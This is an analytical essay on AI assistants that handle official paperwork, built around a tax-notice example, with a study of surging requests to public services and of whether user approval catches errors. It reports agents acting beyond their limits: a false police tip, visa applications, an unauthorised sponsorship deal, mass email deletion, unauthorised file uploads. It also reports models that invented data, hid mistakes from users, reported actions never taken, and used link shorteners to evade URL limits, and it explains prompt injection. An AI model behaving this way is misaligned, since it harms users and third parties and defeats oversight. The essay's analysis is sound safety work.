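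Other government projects have moved faster because they attempt less. In May 2026, GDS officially launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using official guidance, in the GOV.UK app. Hargrove reports that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March. It reduces the effort of finding out about government services, but users still fill in the forms themselves. Another project, described in the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), starts in January 2027 and will give career advisers AI tools, while trained professionals make the decisions.

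Progress towards an assistant that submits things may be slow. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that, across a wider set of government AI projects, expanding beyond pilots was slow and took a lot of staff time. GDS now prefers a few large projects. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's September statement to Parliament, described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators hadn't intended. Those incidents didn't involve the GOV.UK assistant, but they can't have made it easier to argue for less supervision. In *How might AI agents make work visible?*, a post from the government's AI team, Downs wants agents to show users their work as a human adviser would, so that users can question or refuse it.

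### What assistants cost institutions

People make more requests when making them is less of a burden. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for reporting problems to the city of Boston that increased reports by 33%. They use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI tools strain a public service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests.

To look for it, they surveyed 12 countries and 13 kinds of government business, from benefits and tax to courts and public consultations. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might be flooding. The first author reviewed these and passed 2,210 on for closer study, in which models gathered evidence and criticised each case before a person made the final decision. A case had to meet three criteria:

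- There was a plausible and specific way for AI to make requests to the service cheaper.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation. A rising graph wasn't enough.
- The government, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper or a peer-reviewed study, had attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The 84 are less than 4% of the original list, but that share doesn't measure how many services AI affects, because the model had picked candidates that looked promising and most of those that failed did so because nobody had publicly blamed AI.

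Schmitz and colleagues found that requests became more complex in 90% of the surges and more numerous in 60%, with both happening in half. In Germany, some social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely attribute a 55% rise in new cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits with fake medical certificates made by AI. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organisation TNO working with Schmitz, describes a municipality and a court that spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that didn't exist.

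Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data don't show that AI caused any of these surges. Demand for public services also depends on the economy, changes in the law and much else. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of the surges in those figures began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have independently made the same mistake of blaming AI. This is reasonable, but the officials aren't fully independent, because they read similar news, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame AI rather than its own staffing.

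Loosemore notes that benefit appeals in the UK have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. This rise is also hard to interpret, because appeals had dropped during the pandemic and 2022 may be a low starting point.

The study covered in Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes the strain so far as moderate and a collapse as unlikely. It does expect more trouble for services where a successful claim is valuable and difficult paperwork used to keep people away. Tax offices and courts fit that description. The article instead presents the study as a warning that public bodies will soon run out of capacity.

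The study also provides very little evidence about unreviewed sending. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign of assistants navigating government websites on their own. They may have missed some cases, because a tax form filled in by an assistant can look exactly like one filled in by its user, whereas a 4,000-page lawsuit is easy to notice. Still, nearly all the flooding the study documented came from people sending AI-written text themselves.

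Some of the cost to institutions comes from people getting what the law already promises them. The Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If assistants helped everyone who qualified to claim, the department would need more money even if every application were perfect. Loosemore argues that many public services depend on confusing procedures to hold down demand, which he considers unfair but politically convenient. Valid claims that people would previously have abandoned are different from lawsuits full of invented precedents, although both add to institutions' workloads.

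### How institutions can respond

Schmitz and colleagues group the possible responses into reducing demand and increasing capacity. The table covers the main ones.

| Response | Effect on the load | Who is likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fewer low-value requests, quickly | Poorer people and anyone disputing a small sum |
| Limits per person | Less repeated filing, but no shorter letters | People with several genuine disputes |
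| Identity checks | Harder to file under many names | People without the right documents, phone or digital skills |
| In-person appointments | Far fewer requests | Disabled people, carers and people who can't leave work |
| Lower or narrower benefits | Less reason to apply | Claimants, including those who have never used AI |
| More staff or AI processing | Faster handling of the same requests | Taxpayers, and people with unusual cases if software handles them badly |
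| Simpler or automatic services | Fewer and shorter requests | People whose circumstances don't fit the form |

Fees are the easiest to introduce. Australia has considered bringing back charges for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. But a flat fee mostly deters people with little money or little at stake. If the IRS charged $60 to dispute a CP2000, Maria would pay it to avoid $2,775 in tax she doesn't owe, but someone wrongly billed $50 would lose less by paying the bill. In many places the law also prohibits fees for welfare applications.

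Limits on how often a person can file only work if the institution can reliably tell people apart. When Japanese authorities blocked consultation comments from certain internet addresses, they risked shutting out other people who shared the connection. Digital identity is more precise, and it could save honest applicants some typing because the service can fill in details it already holds. But it wouldn't show whether a user has read what she sends. Maria's assistant works from her account, so an identity check would correctly confirm that the account is hers. An institution could try to block assistants altogether, if the law allows it, but users would then lose their help.

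Existing rules can be a poor fit for AI-written requests. Public bodies in the UK can refuse information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer points out that the regulator's guidance on vexatious requests focuses on their burden, motive and value rather than on how someone produced them. If a thousand people each sent one polite, AI-written request, a public body might have no good reason to call any of them vexatious.

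Adding capacity avoids turning people away, but staff cost money and the law often limits automated decisions. Governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, usually for one step such as sorting public comments. They added barriers in 14. Schmitz and colleagues still expect barriers to become the usual response in an emergency, because larger reforms can take years.

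Simpler services look like the best option where there is time to build them. TNO suggests paying some benefits automatically, so that eligible people don't have to apply. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government roadmap outlines next steps for digital transformation* (2026), the UK is also exploring a single government mailbox for citizens' letters, which could make notices easier to find with or without an assistant. The rule requiring brokers to report what customers paid for newer shares is a reform of this kind. If it had covered Maria's older shares, the IRS could have initially proposed about $225, and she would have had little to dispute.

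Simplification also hurts some people. Structured forms are easier to process than letters, but some people, like Maria, need a letter to explain their answer. She uses hers to say that she accepts part of the change. If a new form left no room for that explanation, the IRS would have less to read, but her answer would be less accurate. Loosemore also expects governments to tighten vague rules, which would take away some of the discretion that officials now use to help people.

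### Would review by users reduce the load?

The surges in submissions seen so far give little reason to think that requiring users to read everything first would protect institutions. In most cases, a person had already handled the text before sending it. Copying a complaint into a government website takes more effort than pressing "approve", and that effort didn't prevent the surges.

Delay alone doesn't help the tax office much either. Suppose assistants draft 1,000 tax objections a week and users take three days to approve each one. The office gets the first objections three days later, and then 1,000 a week as before. It gets fewer only if users reject some drafts or never review them. If they reject one in ten, the office still has 900 a week to read.

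Users also have little reason to reject a weak but honest claim. If an appeal costs 12p and has a 5% chance of saving £200, it is worth £10 on average to the person who sends it. The user doesn't pay for the hours officials spend on the 95% of appeals that fail. Review would let her check that the appeal is true and that she wants to make it, but it wouldn't make her pay for that time. It is also unlikely to shorten a 4,000-page submission, because hardly anyone would read one before approving it.

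Review could make a bigger difference to messages that no person would bother to send. An assistant might ask about a claim every morning. If assistants did this for 10,000 claimants, they would send 300,000 messages in a 30-day month. Few users would keep approving a daily enquiry for long, so review would stop most of these messages. A status page that assistants could check would also stop most of them, with less effort for everyone, and claimants without an assistant could use it too.

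Review could also save institutions work by catching errors. If Maria's assistant wrongly tells the IRS that the share sale wasn't hers, an examiner has to deal with the objection, send another notice and then read the correction. A careful user would stop that letter before it went out, and both sides would avoid the extra correspondence. Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure how much of the extra work comes from such mistakes, so it's unclear how much work review would save even if users caught every one.

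## How do assistants go wrong when nobody checks what they send?

An assistant that answers Maria's tax notice on its own could misread the letter or invent a fact to complete the form. It could do more than she asked, or tell her it had done something it hadn't. It could also follow instructions that an outsider planted in a message. People make most of these mistakes too, but a person who is unsure often hesitates or asks someone, while a language model can write a wrong reply as fluently as a right one.

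The assistant also gets little feedback on official business. A failed test can expose a mistake in its code within seconds, but when it uploads a reply to the IRS, the website only confirms that a file arrived. If Maria hasn't read the reply, the first person to notice a mistake in it may be an examiner, several weeks later.

### Misreading the letter

A language model interprets a letter partly from its words and partly from patterns it learned from similar letters. This works well for ordinary mail, but the model can mistake an unusual letter for a more common kind. Many letters that give an amount and a date to respond by are bills. A CP2000 gives both, but it is only a proposal. An assistant that mistakes it for a bill could pay the $3,000 or tick the box to accept the proposal.

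Dates are also easy to get wrong. Suppose the notice is dated 1 March and Maria scans it on 9 March. Her 30 days end on 31 March, but an assistant that counts from the scan will treat 8 April as the deadline and send an otherwise good reply a week late. The assistant could also confuse the CP2000 with the later notice of deficiency.

An early misreading affects everything that follows. If the assistant decides at the start that Maria owes $3,000, it has no reason to look for her purchase records, and its letter will be consistent with the mistake. Asking the same model to check the letter may not help much, especially if it works from its own summary instead of rereading the notice.

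### Inventing a fact to complete a form

An assistant may make up information it needs to finish a task. Suppose a web form won't continue until someone enters what Maria paid for her shares. If Maria can't remember, she can phone her broker, but an assistant can always produce a plausible number instead. The finished form won't show whether the assistant copied the number from a statement or made it up. Training can make this problem worse if it rewards finishing tasks more than honestly reporting failure.

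An assistant that can't find Maria's old brokerage statement might look up a share price from roughly the right year and enter a cost of $17,000. Her gain would then appear to be $3,000 instead of $1,500, and she would pay $450 in tax instead of $225. If the assistant guessed $20,500, she would be claiming a loss she never had. Both costs look reasonable, and an examiner would have to ask for the records to find out they were wrong.

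Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes a similar case at OpenAI. In May 2026, an unreleased model was looking for revenue data. It tried access keys that people had left exposed in public code repositories, and one of them worked, but it still couldn't retrieve the data. It then made up the figures and falsely cited the website it was supposed to use as their source. OpenAI discovered this ten days later.

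Another model submitted a false tip to a police website. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", added a street named on the page, and submitted the form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

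The model's instructions didn't clearly rule this out. The Indian Express reports that they prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A witness statement doesn't destroy anything, so the word "destructive" gave the model little guidance. A user who tells an assistant not to do anything drastic is likewise relying on it to judge what counts as drastic.

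Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, since a model asked for an example of a completed form will naturally write one. But even if Anthropic is right, the police would have received a false statement.

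A spam filter on the police website stopped the tip before investigators saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. No user had asked for the tip, and the task was stranger than anything Maria would request, so the case doesn't show how often a consumer assistant would do this. The delay is more relevant to her, because if a company can take ten weeks to notice a false statement in its own tests, a user who never reads her assistant's letters could easily take longer than 30 days.

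### Going beyond the instruction

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. In one test, an unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form to fill in. After the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form. Search Engine Journal also describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

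An assistant can make the Haiku error without being persistent. The model was following the rule but was wrong about which button was the last one. If Maria tells an assistant to prepare her upload and then stop, it could send the upload by the same mistake, because websites don't use a standard label for the step that makes a form final.

The US State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications to its live website. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, whereas HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to May and August 2026 and describes them as incomplete. Both report that the department didn't process any. Anthropic hasn't named the agency in the practice-form case, so that case and this one may be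 the same incident.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Consumer assistants can't use this remedy because they need live websites for most of what people ask them to do.

Assistants have also overstepped outside tests, while working for real users. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an assistant to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed. It sent messages to people connected with the event and had a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reports that this went against his instructions and that he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he paid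 nearly €4,000 just to attend.

Heyneman's assistant pursued the goal he gave it but ignored a limit on how to reach it. Negotiations can easily fail this way because each message from the other side is a reminder of the goal, while the spending limit appears only once, at the beginning. Maria's request to "sort out the tax notice" has a similar problem, because agreeing to pay $3,000 would sort it out faster than finding a ten-year-old brokerage statement.

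An assistant can also lose an instruction completely. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting messages by the thousands, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, she explained that she had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but that her real one was so large that the agent lost her instruction.

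This can happen because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a job exceeds the limit, the software often replaces the earlier text with a summary, and anything the summary leaves out no longer affects the model. Maria might tell her assistant in January never to write to the IRS without asking her. If it processes her mail for three months before the notice arrives, the instruction survives only if the software stores it somewhere permanent. Yue's agent behaved well on the small inbox, so a successful trial on a small job doesn't show that an agent will be reliable on a larger one.

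An assistant that oversteps can harm other people without causing its user any trouble. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. The summary is AI-generated, so its details may be wrong. If it is accurate, the user would have seen only that he had moved up the list.

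Assistants can also put files in the wrong place. OpenAI disclosed two cases in which models tried to get around the limits of their tools by uploading files to the internet without their user's permission. One of the files was a photograph that the model had received as part of its task. If the IRS website rejected Maria's brokerage statement for being too large, an assistant that behaved the same way might upload it to a public file-sharing site and send the IRS a link. Other people could then open the statement, even if the IRS never did.

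### Regretting a reply that was good enough

An assistant can do a task competently and still leave its user wishing it had asked first. Pochampally, An and Chen call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026). They gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five tasks to do with the agent OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. The agent looked up a payment deadline, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, and wrote and sent an email to a professor.

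After each task, the students rated the agent on several five-point scales. The email stood out:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking them, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still considered the email adequate or good. One acknowledged having told the agent to send it, but still thought a person should review it first in case there was context to add or leave out.

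Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew their trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone didn't have this effect. The comparison is weak because the agent only checked the assignment files in what was supposed to be the high-stakes task. It didn't submit them, so students could still correct any mistakes. The email also had the lowest success rating, so it's hard to tell whether students regretted that it was sent or were disappointed with how it was written. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways.

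Even so, the student who wanted to leave something out had a point that applies to Maria. If her assistant got the tax reduced to $225 by sending a full year's brokerage statement, its reply would pass an accuracy test, even if she would have preferred to send only the page about this sale.

### Misreporting what was done

Users who don't review an action beforehand usually depend on the assistant's report afterwards. The same model writes that report. It may draw on the real results of its tool calls, but it can misread those results, leave out an awkward one, or describe a step it planned as if it had taken it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who found that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

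OpenAI found cases that looked more deliberate in the summaries its models use to continue long tasks. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions in these summaries to hide mistakes. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if the user asked. Another noticed that the versions of some sources didn't match their labels, and instructed its continuation not to mention it. These instructions matter because the model that continues the task may have little else to go on. An assistant that had attached the wrong year's brokerage statement could pass on the mistake with an instruction not to mention it.

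Misreporting is particularly dangerous when there is a deadline, because the user may not learn of the problem until it is too late to fix. Suppose Maria's assistant uploads her reply on day 12 but misses a final confirmation page, and then tells her that the IRS has received it. If it had reported the problem, she would have had 18 days to fix it. Instead she stops thinking about the notice, misses the deadline, and next receives a notice of deficiency.

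### Following text planted by an outsider

A language model receives Maria's instructions, her mail and the web pages it opens as one long text. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the rest as information, but the model has to apply this distinction itself and sometimes gets it wrong. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this weakness by putting instructions in text the model will read. Anyone who knows Maria's address can try this by sending her an email, without needing her password.

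The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do. The same month, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It described a test in which text planted in an inbox caused its browser agent to send a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

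Defences have improved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded in its own browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, but said this was still a meaningful risk. An attacker can send the same message to thousands of people, and at that rate, 10,000 messages to similar assistants would lead to about 100 successful attacks. The rate could be higher or lower outside these tests.

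A model can weaken these defences itself when it persists with a task. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses that some of its tools can open, partly to block injection attacks. Search Engine Journal reports that several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get around the limit. No outsider had told them to do this. They did it to finish their tasks.

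A forged notice can work without any hidden instructions if it convinces the assistant that it comes from the IRS. Fraud is easy to disguise as official mail because real notices also demand money, ask for private documents and set short deadlines. An assistant that answers mail automatically might respond to a fake CP2000 by sending Maria's brokerage statement, address and taxpayer number. The impostor can also buy the same assistant, or use a free one, and test different versions of the letter in private until one gets a reply.

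An assistant told to be more suspicious may file a genuine notice as a scam, and Maria may then miss her deadline. It is safer to look for the notice in her IRS account, without using any link or address in the message, but some institutions don't offer such accounts, and some genuine notices may not appear in one. If nobody reviews the reply, the assistant makes the whole decision, including whether there was a real letter to answer.

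### Which failures users report

Mittal and colleagues, at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, provide the broadest evidence on how agents fail their users. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026, and looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected. A classifier built on a language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers divided the failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

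| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common category |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Claiming too much certainty (3.6%) |
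| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The only category in its group |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | The only category in its group |

In another 4.2% of the failures, the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have continued. Users in these communities therefore complained more than three times as often about agents asking too little as about agents asking too much. That may partly reflect how annoying each failure is, since an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds and people probably seldom post about it.

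These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how likely Maria's assistant is to fail. People post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and most of the communities were about coding or running language models. The classifier was rarely wrong when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures human readers found in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues also left out plain failures of ability, which probably excludes most misread letters, and none of their 23 categories is specifically about prompt injection. Their results are most useful for understanding how agents overstep and misreport.

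The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each user read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories of failure, said whether they had experienced each failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category. Across the categories, more severe failures tended to be rated harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Acting without asking and reporting actions that never happened were both rated severe and hard to notice.

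The ratings show what people expected to notice, but the survey didn't test whether they would. Some people may also have rated a failure as severe because it was hidden. But if the ratings are right, counting complaints will miss many of the worst failures. For example, only one of 14 people reported an exposure of information, but others may have had information exposed without finding out.

Users' memory of failures is also unreliable. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example of a failure, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it recognised it from experience. A provider that relies on users to report problems will presumably hear about even fewer.

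Most of those surveyed were also better placed than Maria to find mistakes. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. One described listing every change an agent had made to some code, discarding them all, and redoing the work. That person considered the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Maria can't list everything her assistant has led the IRS to believe about her taxes, and she can't discard a letter the IRS already has.

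### What error rates leave out

According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring found one kind of misreporting, instructions to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour, in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in summaries from the training of GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, was 0.27%, about an eighth as high.

Both numbers come from training, count summaries rather than tasks, and include only what the monitoring detected, so neither is the chance that an assistant will mislead its user. A long task may need many summaries. If it needed 20, and each independently had a 0.27% chance of containing such an instruction, the chance of at least one would be about 5%.

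The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes. Suppose an assistant handles each of the five steps from Maria's notice to its report correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes all five without a mistake about 90% of the time. That success rate might be acceptable for returning sweaters, but for 1,000 people with tax notices it means about 100 faulty cases. Many of the faults would be harmless.

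Tests of office work usually count how many tasks an agent completes, which can hide the most important difference here, how much harm its failures cause. Two assistants that each handle 95 of 100 notices correctly would get the same score, even if the first stops and asks for help with the remaining five while the second sends five signed agreements to pay tax that nobody owes. The severity of failures can vary just as much within one product. The Star reports that Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, found Anthropic's Claude Cowork more reliable than OpenClaw for research in fields such as finance and law, but in one test Cowork permanently corrupted a file it was supposed to edit.

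Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who might have expected models to behave better when they recognised a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so such tests seem more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will make a mistake with someone's mail.

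A study that followed several hundred real notices until the institutions responded would give Maria a more useful figure. It would record how many of the assistant's replies were wrong, what the mistakes cost, and how often the assistant had asked before sending. She can't get this from the complaints on Reddit, because nobody counted the tasks that went well, or from OpenAI's rates, because no real tax office was involved.

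## Does asking the user for approval catch the mistakes?

The usual safeguard against these failures is an approval request. Maria's assistant finishes its reply to the tax notice, then asks her whether to send it. OpenAI, Meta and Google all use some version of this safeguard. The request gives Maria a chance to catch a mistake, but she can also approve the reply without noticing one.

### What a reviewer needs

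To catch a mistake, Maria needs the right evidence, enough time and attention, the competence to judge what she sees, and the power to stop the action. An approval request can fail if any of these is missing.

An approval request might show only "Upload response to IRS?", a file name and two buttons. The user couldn't tell from this whether the file was a signed agreement to pay $3,000. A preview of the file would help, but she still couldn't tell whether the assistant had guessed what she paid for her shares.

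*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies approval requests that look fine because the mistake lies in an earlier step. In its example, a user allows an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. A prompt injection makes the assistant copy the raw invoices into a report, which the assistant then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

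They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
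| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With better evidence, the volunteers approved unsafe requests less than half as often, but took about twice as long to decide. Most of the improvement came from showing them more facts. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than Maria, whose assistant is presumably right far more than half the time. Even so, those with the best screen approved about one in four unsafe requests.

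Whether users catch mistakes also depends on their time and competence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these mistakes. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

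Participants also tended to be confident when they missed a hidden mistake, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. Maria could be just as confident about a tax letter. If she doesn't know that the IRS taxes only her gain, a well-written letter agreeing to pay tax on the whole $20,000 will look right to her. The approval request may also reach her phone at work, when she has one minute to spare and her brokerage statement is at home.

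People can miss mistakes even when they are trying to check. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs helped people avoid those designs, but also narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen. Maria might check the spelling and arithmetic in a letter agreeing to the tax without asking whether she should agree.

Finally, the assistant has to ask before it acts, and a refusal has to stop the action. The Claude model that submitted a form because it expected another confirmation page would have asked too late. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents often look for another route after a user refuses permission. That can be useful when the user objects only to the method. But if Maria refuses an upload because the letter is wrong, she doesn't want the assistant to send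 it by fax either.

### How people respond to frequent requests

Much of the data on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can ask before it runs a command or changes a file. In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August, reported 97%.

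Many users turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the assistant run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That often works for code, which programmers can restore, but a letter can't be recalled once the IRS has received it.

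A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Users of Claude Code also rejected 39% of the plans it presented, so they evidently read some of them. However, they may have rejected some harmless plans because they wanted something else.

To test whether people were really checking approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline habituation, meaning that people respond less to something the more often they see it.

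All these figures come from programming, not from people answering official mail. A programmer may see hundreds of requests in a day, while Maria might get one CP2000 in ten years and find it frightening. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

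Maria could still get used to approving her assistant's routine requests without checking them, and the tax form might come after fifty others that week. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A provider that treats repeated approvals as a sign of trust could therefore be wrong, because the user may just be tired of reviewing requests.

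Requests that people can't understand make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. Google DeepMind also expects that attackers may try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

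The closest experiment to Maria's situation is by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

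One group had to approve or deny every action, and approved 40% of the seven unrequested ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Another group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time.

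Some of those approvals were reasonable. In the group that decided on everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. No real money or data was at risk. But people in the rule-writing group approved 24 of the 56 requests to take actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. People in every group reported feeling highly in control.

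### Accepting a plausible answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Researchers first described this problem in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced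 radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Workers accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each mistake they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference.

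Maria has a similar reason to accept her assistant's answer. Approving the letter takes one tap, while rejecting it may mean looking for a ten-year-old brokerage statement, which is the work she wanted to avoid. People who like and trust AI are probably also more likely to connect an assistant to their email.

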